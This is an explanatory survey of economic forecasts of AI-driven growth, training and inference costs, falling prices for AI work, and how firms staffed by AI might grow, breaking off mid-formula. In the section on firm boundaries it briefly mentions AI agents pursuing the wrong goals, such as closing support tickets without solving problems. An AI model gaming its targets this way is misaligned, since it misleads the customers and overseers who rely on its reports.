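# AI and economic growth: what the models project, and how far the cost of scaling digital services could fall

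## Growth, productivity and automation: the basic ideas

Economic growth is the yearly rise in the value of the goods and services an economy produces, usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP). In the United States, average income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, and that average held steady through the arrival of electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, the computer and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises the essay in which the Stanford economist Charles Jones makes this point. Jones adds that a desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Growth economists disagree about whether artificial intelligence will change the 2 percent rate, and their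 estimates differ by a factor of several hundred.

*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) reports that published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), by the economist Tom Cunningham, compiles the individual forecasts. The lowest is 0.07 points a year, from Daron Acemoglu of MIT. Others include 0.15 from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, 0.2 for Europe from IMF economists, 0.4 to 1.3 for the countries most exposed to AI from the OECD, and 1.5 from Goldman Sachs. No forecast in the list falls between 2.8 and 18. Anton Korinek and Don Suh reach 18 percent in a scenario where machines can do all work within 20 years, and the research group Epoch AI reaches 30.

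These entries are not strictly comparable. They differ in whether they measure output per worker or total output, and in whether they cover the United States, Europe or the world. The two largest are also whole growth rates, so AI's addition to the existing trend is two or three points smaller. Adjusting for these differences would still leave most of the gap between the estimates. Shenk calls the difference between Acemoglu's and Korinek's estimates "25-fold", which is too small because it compares Acemoglu's ten-year total of 0.71 percent with Korinek's 18 percent for a single year. The ratio between their annual figures is about 250.

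People at AI companies tend to forecast growth near the top of the range. Moll and Imas (2026) collect examples in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30 percent or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas of economic doublings in the 2030s. Moll and Imas, both economists, think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

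Survey forecasts of growth cluster much more tightly than those of published models. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median answer in every group was annual GDP growth of 2.5 percent, against official and private baselines of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. When told to assume that scenario, they raised their growth figure only to 3.5 percent. Cunningham has argued that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. In Karger and colleagues' data, however, most of the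 spread came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to an economy.

### Levels and rates

Growth rates are hard to judge by feel because they compound. Moll and Imas suggest first deciding how rich the economy might be in 15 years, then working back to the growth rate. An economy that is twice as rich after 15 years has grown by 4.7 percent a year. One that is ten times as rich has grown by 16.6 percent a year, and after another 15 years at that rate it is a hundred times as rich as at the start. An economy growing at 2 percent a year is about a third richer after 15 years. At 30 percent it is 51 times as rich, and if it doubles every year it is nearly 33,000 times as rich.

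If growth starts slowly, it must be faster later for the economy to reach the same size. For example, if an economy grows 2 percent a year for five years and is still to be ten times as rich after 15, it must grow 24.7 percent a year for the remaining ten.

A separate mistake is to confuse a one-time rise in the *level* of output with a lasting rise in its *growth rate*. In an example from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek, excerpted by Cunningham, generative AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive. If cognitive work accounts for 60 percent of the economy, output rises by 18 percent (0.30 × 0.60). Spread over ten years, that adds about 1.7 percentage points to growth each year. Growth then returns to its old rate, though output stays 18 percent higher than it would have been. But if AI speeds up innovation itself, growth might be one percentage point higher every year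 from then on.

If productivity is 100 today and grows at a baseline rate of 1.5 percent a year, it reaches 135 after 20 years. With the one-time gain it reaches 159, with the lasting extra point 164, and with both 193. The lasting point overtakes the one-time gain after about 17 years, and after 50 years productivity is 344 with the lasting point and 248 with the one-time gain. A forecast that covers only the first decade therefore cannot show which kind of effect is at work. Cunningham's entry for this example, 2.8 points a year, adds the two together, although most of that extra growth ends after year ten.

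### Labour, capital and ideas

Growth economists describe output as the result of three inputs. Labour is the work people do. Capital is the stock of buildings, machines and equipment, including computers. Technology, or ideas, is the knowledge of how to combine labour and capital.

Capital is an accumulable input, meaning that its stock grows when people invest part of output instead of consuming it. Investing heavily in machines is not enough to sustain fast growth, however, because machines need people to use them. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, imagines giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would gain most from them. The first billion raises output, the second raises it somewhat less, and by the time the world has ten billion, another billion adds hardly anything because nobody is free to use them.

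A standard formula shows the size of the effect. Let output be *A* × *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6, where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* stands for technology. The 0.6 matches the labour share, since about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. Suppose 100 workers with 100 machines produce an output of 100. If the number of workers stays the same, the next hundred machines add 32 to output, the hundred after that add 23, and the hundred after that add 19. By the tenth hundred the gain is down to 10, a pattern economists call diminishing returns. Doubling both workers and machines would double output, but investment cannot produce more workers as long as all workers are human.

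A thousand workers need a thousand computers, as Jones (2024) puts it in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, but a single new idea can make any number of people more productive. That is why most economists trace long-run growth in income per person to ideas. However, the search for new ideas has diminishing returns. Davidson's full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the last 80 years while the growth rate of income per person has stayed constant.

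Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, the *A* in the formula. Economists can't observe it directly, so they calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of more workers and more machines from output growth. Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent. Capital accounts for 1.2 points (0.4 × 3) and labour for 0.6 (0.6 × 1), so TFP has grown by 1.2 percent. Output per worker has grown by 2 percent, because each worker also has more equipment. The difference matters when comparing forecasts. The same OECD calculation for the United States gives an estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 for output per worker.

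TFP is a remainder, so it includes everything the other terms miss, from better management to data errors, and AI's contribution is hard to isolate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had a small effect on productivity growth as a whole so far, and that the recent American pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

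### Production as a set of tasks

The formula above treats all labour as the same, which suits AI poorly because AI can do some work, such as writing a contract, but not other work, such as fixing a boiler. Most economic models of AI therefore divide production into tasks, some done by people and the rest by capital. Task automation is the switch of a task from people to capital, which for AI means computers running a trained model.

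*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) sets out the simplest model of automation. Each unit of a task takes one unit of labour before automation and one unit of capital afterwards, and the workers move to the remaining tasks. The exponent on capital, 0.4 in the formula above, then becomes the share of tasks that machines do, so automation weakens diminishing returns to capital. When machines do 40 percent of tasks, doubling their number raises output by 32 percent. At 80 percent of tasks, the same doubling raises output by 74 percent. If machines did everything, it would double output, and investment alone could keep the economy growing quickly. This is the basic reason automation can raise growth much more than better tools for the same workers.

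How much larger depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Formally, it is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. An elasticity of zero means the inputs are used in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, while a very high one means buyers hardly care which they get. An elasticity of 1 is an important dividing line. The next two cases use the standard formula with equal weights and fall on either side of that line.

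In the first example, a builder needs both house designs and bricklaying, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Output starts at 100. If AI makes designs ten times as plentiful while the amount of bricklaying stays the same, output rises to 182. With a hundred times as many designs, it reaches 198. More designs alone can never raise output above 200, and without any bricklaying output is zero.

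Video lessons and classroom lessons might be tasks with an elasticity of 2. Ten times as many video lessons raise output from 100 to 433, a hundred times as many raise it to 3,025, and adding more keeps raising it without limit. If classroom teaching stopped, output would fall, but not to zero.

Spending shares also move in opposite directions in the two examples. Each task starts with half of all spending. When designs become ten times as plentiful, their price falls so far that their share drops to 9 percent. The same increase in video lessons raises their share to 76 percent. Farming has followed the same pattern as the designs, with its share of GDP shrinking as its productivity soared. Economists call the resulting drift of spending toward slow-improving work Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, and Aghion and colleagues build their treatment of AI around it. An essential task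 that improves slowly is a weak link that limits total output, however abundant everything else becomes.

The same measure applies to labour and capital as a whole. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put the elasticity between the two at no more than 1 today, so labour, the scarcer one, limits output. Their central question is whether AI will let capital replace labour closely enough to drive growth on its own. This could happen even if the elasticity between tasks stayed low. For example, a building would still need both design and bricklaying, but machines could do the bricklaying.

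### Explosive and hyperbolic growth

Davidson defines explosive growth as 30 percent a year, ten times the recent world rate of about 3 percent. At that rate, the world economy would double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. The switch from steam and water power to electricity, which took Britain and the United States about 70 years, would take about seven years.

Growth is exponential when its rate stays constant, and hyperbolic when its rate rises with the level of output. Hyperbolic growth can start slowly, but it keeps accelerating, and in the equations output becomes infinite at a finite date. In the table below, output starts at 100 on each path. On the hyperbolic path the growth rate starts at 2 percent and rises in proportion to output, so it is 4 percent once output has doubled.

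| Years from now | Steady 2 percent | Steady 30 percent | Hyperbolic | Growth rate on the hyperbolic path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2% |
| 10 | 122 | 1,379 | 125 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 149 | 19,005 | 167 | 3.3% |
| 30 | 181 | 262,000 | 250 | 5% |
| 40 | 221 | 3.6 million | 500 | 10% |
| 45 | 244 | 13.4 million | 1,000 | 20% |
| 49 | 264 | 38.3 million | 5,000 | 100% |
| 50 | 269 | 49.8 million | infinite | infinite |

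For decades the hyperbolic path is easy to mistake for ordinary growth. It does not become explosive in Davidson's sense until about year 47, and it overtakes the steady 30 percent path only in the last hour of year 50. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the date when the equation's output becomes infinite is best read as a sign that growth accelerates until a limit the equation leaves out, such as energy or land, stops it.

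In the general form given by Aghion and colleagues, the stock of ideas *A* increases by *A*^(1+φ) per year. When φ is zero, *A* grows exponentially. When φ is above zero, *A* passes every finite number before the date 1/(φ*A*₀^φ), where *A*₀ is the starting stock. They call this a "Type II" growth explosion. In their "Type I", the growth rate also rises without limit but stays finite at every date. Writers often use "singularity" for both, which has caused much confusion.

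### Where the idea came from

The idea that AI might speed up its own development is older than any economic model of it. In *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (1966), the mathematician I. J. Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", but his argument did not cover wages, investment or GDP.

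The economics of automation developed separately. To explain why some countries are so much richer than others, Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, studied inventions that reduce the need for labour but raise the need for capital, and found that only countries with high productivity adopt them. Two decades later, Aghion and colleagues applied the task framework to research as well as ordinary production, and asked under what conditions Good's explosion would appear in the growth figures. They found that full automation could produce one, but that a few essential human tasks could prevent it.

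Davidson's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) looked at a much longer history. Ten thousand years ago the world economy took perhaps 3,000 years to double. A curve that David Roodman fitted to the whole record since then reaches infinity by 2047, though the early data are very uncertain. Davidson explains the acceleration by a feedback loop in which new ideas made it possible to feed more people, who then came up with more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when families in rich countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier, and growth soon stopped accelerating. AI could restore the loop, because extra wealth would buy more computers to run more AI systems that come up with ideas. This would produce explosive growth only if AI could replace people in most jobs, including scientific research and running factories. Davidson put the chance of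 AI-driven explosive growth by 2100 at 10 percent or more. That is roughly a better than 30 percent chance that human-level AI arrives in time, multiplied by a better than one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows if it does.

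## Train once, run many copies: what an extra unit of AI work costs

In Davidson's feedback loop, extra wealth buys more AI workers, so the strength of the loop depends on what AI work costs. A developer first trains a model by running a very long computation that sets its weights, the billions of numbers inside it. Anyone who holds the weights can then copy them onto more computers and put every copy to work, a stage engineers call inference. Training is a fixed cost, the same whether the model goes on to do one hour of work or a billion, while inference has a marginal cost because each further hour of work needs more computing.

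Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and each hour of its work then takes $2 of computing. If customers use 10 million hours, training adds $100 to the cost of each hour, and the average cost is $102. If they use 10 billion hours, training adds 10 cents, and the average cost is $2.10. The marginal cost is $2 in both cases. At 2,000 working hours a year, 10 million hours is a year's work for 5,000 full-time employees, and 10 billion hours is a year's work for five million.

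Human workers need training too, but a medical school that has trained one doctor must start again with the next. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI point out that developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, while a running copy needs only a few dozen. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a formal model of when firms replace staff, therefore splits an AI worker's cost into training expenditure, spread over an accounting period, and the running cost per unit of time. If competition forces a developer to replace its model after a year, the developer must recover the whole training bill from one year's work.

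Marginal cost is easy to confuse with market price and total spending. The market price is what a customer pays, including the seller's profit margin. Total spending is price multiplied by quantity, so it can rise while the price falls. In May 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens (words or parts of words) for its model Kimi K2.6, and OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla guess that Moonshot sells at close to cost and that half of OpenAI's price is gross margin. If they are right, GPT-5.5 costs less than four times as much per token to run as Kimi K2.6.

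Part of the cost of running a model is also shared. To produce each token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve every user whose request is in the same batch. Emberson and Sevilla estimate the effect for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6. By their formula, the rack produces about 11,000 tokens a second with 10 users and about 667,000 with 870 users, which makes the cost per token 58 times lower. Beyond 870 users, the chips have no spare computing power, so adding users doesn't lower the cost per token any further. Real racks are slower than the formula implies, but an extra user still costs almost nothing while a rack has plenty of spare capacity. Once it is full, serving more users requires more chips.

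Longer inputs also raise the cost of each token. Epoch AI estimates that the world's newest Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with requests of 128,000 tokens, which are common when an AI agent works through a large codebase. Each token therefore takes about 40 times as much hardware with the longer requests.

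### Why doubling the computers can more than double the output

Erdil and Besiroglu argued in March 2025 that AI has increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Let *T* be the computing used to train a model, *I* the computing used to run it, and *f*(*T*, *I*) the amount of useful work that results, such as lines of code of a certain quality. The argument needs two assumptions.

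The first is that twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work. In symbols, *f*(*T*, *I*) = *g*(*T*) × *I*, where *g*(*T*) is the work a model with training *T* does per unit of running computation.

The second is that developers can trade training against inference without changing the output. They can train a small model on the answers of a large one (distillation), which takes more training but less inference per answer. Or they can train less and let the model reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Formally, *f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(*T*/*x*, *I* × *x*^*c*) for any *x*, where *c* determines how much extra inference makes up for less training. A model with a tenth of the training needs ten times the inference to do the same work if *c* is 1, but only about three times as much if *c* is 0.5. Erdil and Besiroglu take *c* to be around 1,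 based on earlier research at Epoch AI, with substantial uncertainty.

The second assumption holds for any *x*, so we can set *x* equal to *T*. This reduces training to one unit and gives *f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(1, *I* × *T*^*c*). The first assumption makes this equal to *g*(1) × *I* × *T*^*c*. Since *g*(1) is a constant, output is proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*.

Doubling both kinds of computing therefore multiplies output by 2 × 2^*c*, which is 4 when *c* is 1 and about 2.8 when *c* is 0.5. The table uses *c* = 1 and gives computing in units of 10^26 arithmetic operations.

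| Model | Training | Inference | Total computing | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B: twice as many copies of A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C: twice the training | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D: twice the training and twice the inference | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Model D uses twice as much computing as Model A and produces four times as much output, because the extra chips both run more work and reduce the computing needed for each unit of work.

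The formula also links fixed cost to marginal cost. If *c* is 1 and dollars are proportional to computing, raising the training budget in the earlier example from $1 billion to $2 billion cuts the running cost from $2 an hour to $1. For a developer with 10 million hours to sell, this raises the average cost per hour from $102 to $201. For a developer with 10 billion hours to sell, it lowers the average from $2.10 to $1.20. A larger market therefore justifies more training, which makes each hour cheaper to supply.

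Human economies have a weaker form of the same advantage, because a country cannot copy its best engineer. Twice as many people can produce twice as much with existing technology, and the additional researchers among them also improve the technology. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that anyone who accepts increasing returns in human economies should find the case for increasing returns from AI much stronger. In their simplest illustration, the AI systems also make the chips they run on, and growth becomes hyperbolic.

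They concede several limits. One is that the trade between training and inference usually works over only a few factors of ten, because extra reasoning cannot make up for a near-total lack of training. The argument can still hold if the trade works while the ratio of training to inference stays within fixed bounds. Suppose *c* is 1 and the trade works only when training is between one and four times inference. A developer starts with 2 units of training and half a unit of inference. Running four times as many copies raises inference to 2 and quadruples output. The developer then doubles training to 4 and halves inference to 1, which leaves output unchanged. Both inputs are now twice their starting amounts, output is four times as large, and the ratio is back at four to one, so the developer can repeat the steps.

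The repetition can't continue forever, because every product needs some minimum of computing. A model can't write an original token with less than about one arithmetic operation, and at some point more training no longer improves performance on a given task. The claim is therefore that returns increase for some number of doublings, which Erdil and Besiroglu do not specify.

They also assume stable prices, although a fourfold increase in one kind of work normally makes it less valuable. In the earlier example of a builder who needs both designs and bricklaying, four times as many designs would raise the output of buildings by only 60 percent. The table shows a quadrupling of AI work, which could raise GDP by far less. The assumption that twice as many copies do twice as much work also leaves out the cost of coordinating and checking them.

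### The price of a fixed level of ability

Developers rarely publish their costs, so most evidence on how fast AI work is getting cheaper comes from prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. It multiplies the tokens each model used on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, by the lowest price any provider charged for them. It then estimates how the price of reaching a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. For models that offered the best value at the time, that price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. The fall looked similar on software repairs, but that estimate rests on only 21 observations.

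To find out how much of the fall came from better technology, the researchers looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. After also removing the effect of better hardware, they attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms. Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins accounted for the rest. Of these three causes, only thinner margins can lower the price without lowering the marginal cost, and margins can't keep shrinking once they reach zero.

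Other estimates range from far slower to far faster. Du (2026) reports in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and that they now halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Epoch AI estimated earlier that prices were falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score.

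| What is measured | Change in price per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A token from a mid-priced model | falls 1.6-fold | Du |
| A token from a low-priced model | falls 1.9-fold | Du |
| A whole benchmark run at a fixed score | falls 5- to 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |
| A token from the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score | falls 9- to 900-fold | Epoch AI |
| A whole benchmark run with the newest leading models | rises 3- to 18-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |

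The estimates disagree mostly because they hold different things fixed. Du's rates compare models in the same price class, but low-priced models can do much more in 2026 than they could in 2024. The Epoch AI estimate holds the score fixed but measures only the price per token, and newer models often use many more tokens to answer a question. Its fastest declines also come from the most recent year in the data. Gundlach and colleagues' range is the best guide to the cost of a given ability because it reflects both the price per token and the number of tokens needed.

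Even this range averages over very different cases. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Benchmarks may also exaggerate the fall in price. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), small models trained on the output of large ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere.

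### From tokens to finished work

The amount an employer pays for a finished task depends on the number of tokens in each attempt, the price per token and the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose one model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten, while another costs $4 and succeeds eight times in ten. The first is cheaper per attempt, but each success costs $10 on average, compared with $5 for the second.

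On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the number of tokens needed has fallen more than the cost. To solve about 27 percent of the problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million in December. Because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, Epoch AI estimated that the total cost fell only about threefold. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold in a year, the low end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found.

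The cost of using AI for office work has fallen at a similar pace. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested 24 models on 690 workplace tasks. The best agent of 2024, which ran on GPT-4, completed 43 percent of them. By 2026, Qwen3.5 could beat that result at about one-hundredth of the cost, a drop of roughly tenfold a year. The best agent of 2026, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7 percent. Costs per task still differed about a hundredfold across the models, so the choice of model can affect a buyer's costs as much as two years of falling prices.

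Counting failures can change which model is the better buy. *AutoDataBench* (2026) had AI agents write practice tasks for training other models, and included the cost of rejected tasks in the cost of each usable one. A usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69, depending on the agent. Two agents with almost the same quality score differed 2.3-fold in cost. Costs can also rise for reasons that no price list shows. A third agent spent $747 because its cache, which stores text the model has already processed, never switched on. With a typical cache, it would have spent $168.

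These figures leave out most of the human time that the task still requires. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, notes that two agents with similar accuracy can need quite different amounts of human checking, so a low running cost does not guarantee a profit.

### AI bills and wages

List prices give a rough hourly rate for AI. Some Apple engineers can reportedly use up to $300 of tokens a day. Epoch AI calculates that this buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, after paying for the much longer text the models read. At the speeds Epoch AI observed, an hour of uninterrupted writing costs about $9 with Claude and $1.50 with Kimi. In that hour, Kimi would write about as many words as a novel contains. The $2 in the opening example is therefore realistic for a cheap model, although here it is a price, and the provider's actual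 cost may be lower.

Agents at the frontier cost much more per hour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research staff ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Average use was therefore at least $940 a day, which gives a rough lower bound of $38 for each hour an agent worked, assuming each researcher worked one standard day. That is in the range of a skilled person's hourly wage, though an agent may do much more or much less in an hour than a person would.

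Comparing what AI and people cost for the same finished job is more informative. Jarred Sumner used Claude to rewrite Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, in another programming language. *The Rustification of Bun* reports that this took 11 days and about $165,000 of AI at list prices, and quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team would have needed a full year. If that team had four engineers who each cost $200,000 a year, it would have cost $800,000, nearly five times as much. Anthropic makes Claude and owns Bun, so it probably paid less than $165,000 for the computing.

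Sumner set up about 50 automated Claude workflows, which generated more than a million lines of code for less than 17 cents a line. That cost excludes Sumner's own time, but even at $300,000 a year, 11 days of an engineer's time costs only about $9,000.

Rewriting a program is unusually well suited to AI, however, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do. The saving would be smaller on a project where people first have to work out what to build. Research also requires paying for the computing used in experiments. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, counts both this expense and labour when it measures agents' research ability in money.

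### Why the bills keep rising

Total spending on AI has risen quickly while the price of a given ability has fallen. According to the investor Tunguz, the median OpenAI researcher used $14 of AI a day in late March 2026 and more than $600 a day by mid-August. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put the figure at $2,400 a day. That would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, which is more than most engineers earn.

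The $2,400 is the number of tokens multiplied by OpenAI's list price. It is not the price of a unit of AI work, which did not rise 170-fold between March and November, or OpenAI's own cost. If half of the list price is margin, as Emberson and Sevilla guess for GPT models, the computing costs OpenAI about $1,200. When chips are scarce, however, a researcher's use leaves OpenAI with fewer tokens to sell, so the company may give up closer to the full $2,400.

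Heavier use explains most of the increase. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median number of tokens written for each active user inside OpenAI rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. Even if prices were falling tenfold a year, they would have dropped less than fourfold over those seven months. The number of users is also growing. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Spending on AI has so far followed the pattern of the video lessons in the earlier example, where a lower price increased purchases enough to raise total spending. The comparison is imperfect because AI also became more capable during those months, which would have raised demand even at a constant price.

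Another cause is that the newest models use more computation per question. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the leading models on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. They cite an extreme case from 2024, when OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles. When they held the cost of a run constant, progress on the graduate-level science questions was only about half as fast.

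The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this will be a lasting burden. Developers increasingly improve models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and is rewarded for success. Ord holds that this helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, which users pay for every time they use the model. Unlike the cost of training, that cost can't be spread over more customers. Ord estimated from charts OpenAI published with its first reasoning model that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.

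In Erdil and Besiroglu's terms, Ord's estimate implies a *c* of 0.5 for this kind of training, since 10,000^0.5 is 100. Doubling both inputs would then multiply output by 2.8 instead of 4. Returns would still increase, but more slowly, and each extra unit of training would do less to lower the marginal cost.

Epoch AI replies that the burden is real at first but does not last. If prices for a fixed ability kept falling tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. At fivefold, the low end of the measured range, it would cost $2,000 after two years. Epoch AI also points out that Ord's estimate rests on a few points from charts with no numbers on one axis, and that better training methods have probably improved the trade-off since. The price data support Epoch AI on tasks that models could already do a year or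 two ago. Ord's concern still applies to work that always needs the latest model, such as frontier research, because the user moves to a newer, more expensive model before the old one becomes cheap.

The last constraint is the supply of chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people used was growing about tenfold. If every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The newest Nvidia chips, which made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, could supply 500 million tokens a second when requests were very long. These estimates are uncertain, partly because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large their models are.

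According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold over the year to late 2026, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing for training and inference in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Memory is also scarce. During inference, chips spend much of their time reading weights and earlier text from memory, so a shortage of fast memory limits output even when there is spare computing power. The price of a standard computer memory module rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, according to the software writer Alderson. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

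A chip shortage pushes the market price of AI work above the cost of running the model. The electricity and wear for one more hour of work may cost no more than before, but a new customer must outbid someone else for the chip. Anthropic has responded by cutting quotas at peak hours, which rations AI without raising its price. Emberson and Sevilla expect the largest models to become more expensive and to be used mainly for work that justifies the expense, such as coding, while everyone else moves to small models that soon match today's best. Alderson expects supply to tighten through 2027 and to ease only when many new chip factories open in 2028. Until then, the number of AI workers can grow only as fast as new chips and more efficient software allow, even if copying the weights costs very little.

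## How a firm staffed by AI could expand, and what would still limit it

Software companies could copy their products for almost nothing long before modern AI, yet they hired more people as they grew. A search engine can show the same page to a billion users, but the company needs employees to sell advertising, answer complaints and keep a larger system running, and those employees need managers. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts Google at about 200,000 employees, with 30,000 middle managers (Patel, 2025).

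Suppose an accounting program costs $1 a year per customer to run, and a support employee who costs $60,000 a year can look after 2,000 customers. Support then costs $30 a year per customer, 30 times as much as running the program. With a million customers, the company needs 500 support employees. If each manager supervises ten people, it also needs 50 managers, and five more people to manage them. Another million customers would require nearly as many people again.

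AI already does some of this work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) describes the payments company Klarna, which used OpenAI's models to automate more than 700 customer service roles, and a Salesforce product that finds potential customers, contacts them and books meetings. The rewriting of Bun showed that engineering costs can fall too. There is much less evidence about management, which matters most for how large a firm can become.

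Patel imagines a company in which AI does all of these jobs, including the chief executive's. In the essay, developed with Erdil and Besiroglu, Patel assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can. Patel is only 25 percent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work. Patel mainly argues that AI workers would have advantages as a group, because a company could copy them and combine what they learn.

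### Why firms have boundaries

*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) summarises the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 theory of firm size, in which a firm expands when directing work internally is cheaper than buying it on the market. Besides the price, buying involves costs such as finding a supplier and negotiating and enforcing a contract. The costs of directing work internally tend to rise as a firm grows and its managers lose track of what is happening.

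Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the obstacles to a firm's unlimited growth seem to come from human limitations that AI need not share. People communicate slowly and know more than they can put into words. Most would rather not work, so employers have to monitor them. AI agents could exchange information almost instantly, and developers could in principle design them not to shirk.

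A firm staffed by AI may still have to monitor its staff. Hadfield and Koh stress that developers cannot be sure what goals a trained model is pursuing. An AI agent that never gets tired may still pursue the wrong target, such as closing support tickets quickly without solving customers' problems.

Coase's comparison also shows why cheaper coordination does not necessarily produce larger firms. Suppose a company can manage a task internally for $100 or outsource it for $120. If AI lowers the internal cost to $50 and the outside cost to $70, the company keeps the work. If the outside cost falls to $40 instead, the company outsources the task and becomes smaller, even though its internal cost has halved.

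### Copying staff and managers

The simplest advantage Patel describes is that a company could copy its best people. Google could run a million AI engineers with the skill and judgment of its most admired programmers. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and give each copy a different project. Hiring and training would no longer limit growth. Patel writes that each extra copy would cost "pennies", though it would need chips to run on.

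Managers could be copied in the same way. Patel imagines AI versions of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing all 30,000 middle managers. The copies would review every code change and handle every negotiation according to one plan. Patel thinks this would remove the principal–agent problem, in which employees pursue their own interests or lack the judgment to serve the company's.

Ide and Talamàs offer a formal way to think about such a firm. In their model, workers take on projects, each containing a problem of unknown difficulty. A worker with knowledge *z* can solve a fraction *z* of the problems alone and brings the rest to a more knowledgeable "solver". Each question takes a fraction *h* of the solver's time, so one solver can support 1/(*h* × (1 − *z*)) workers.

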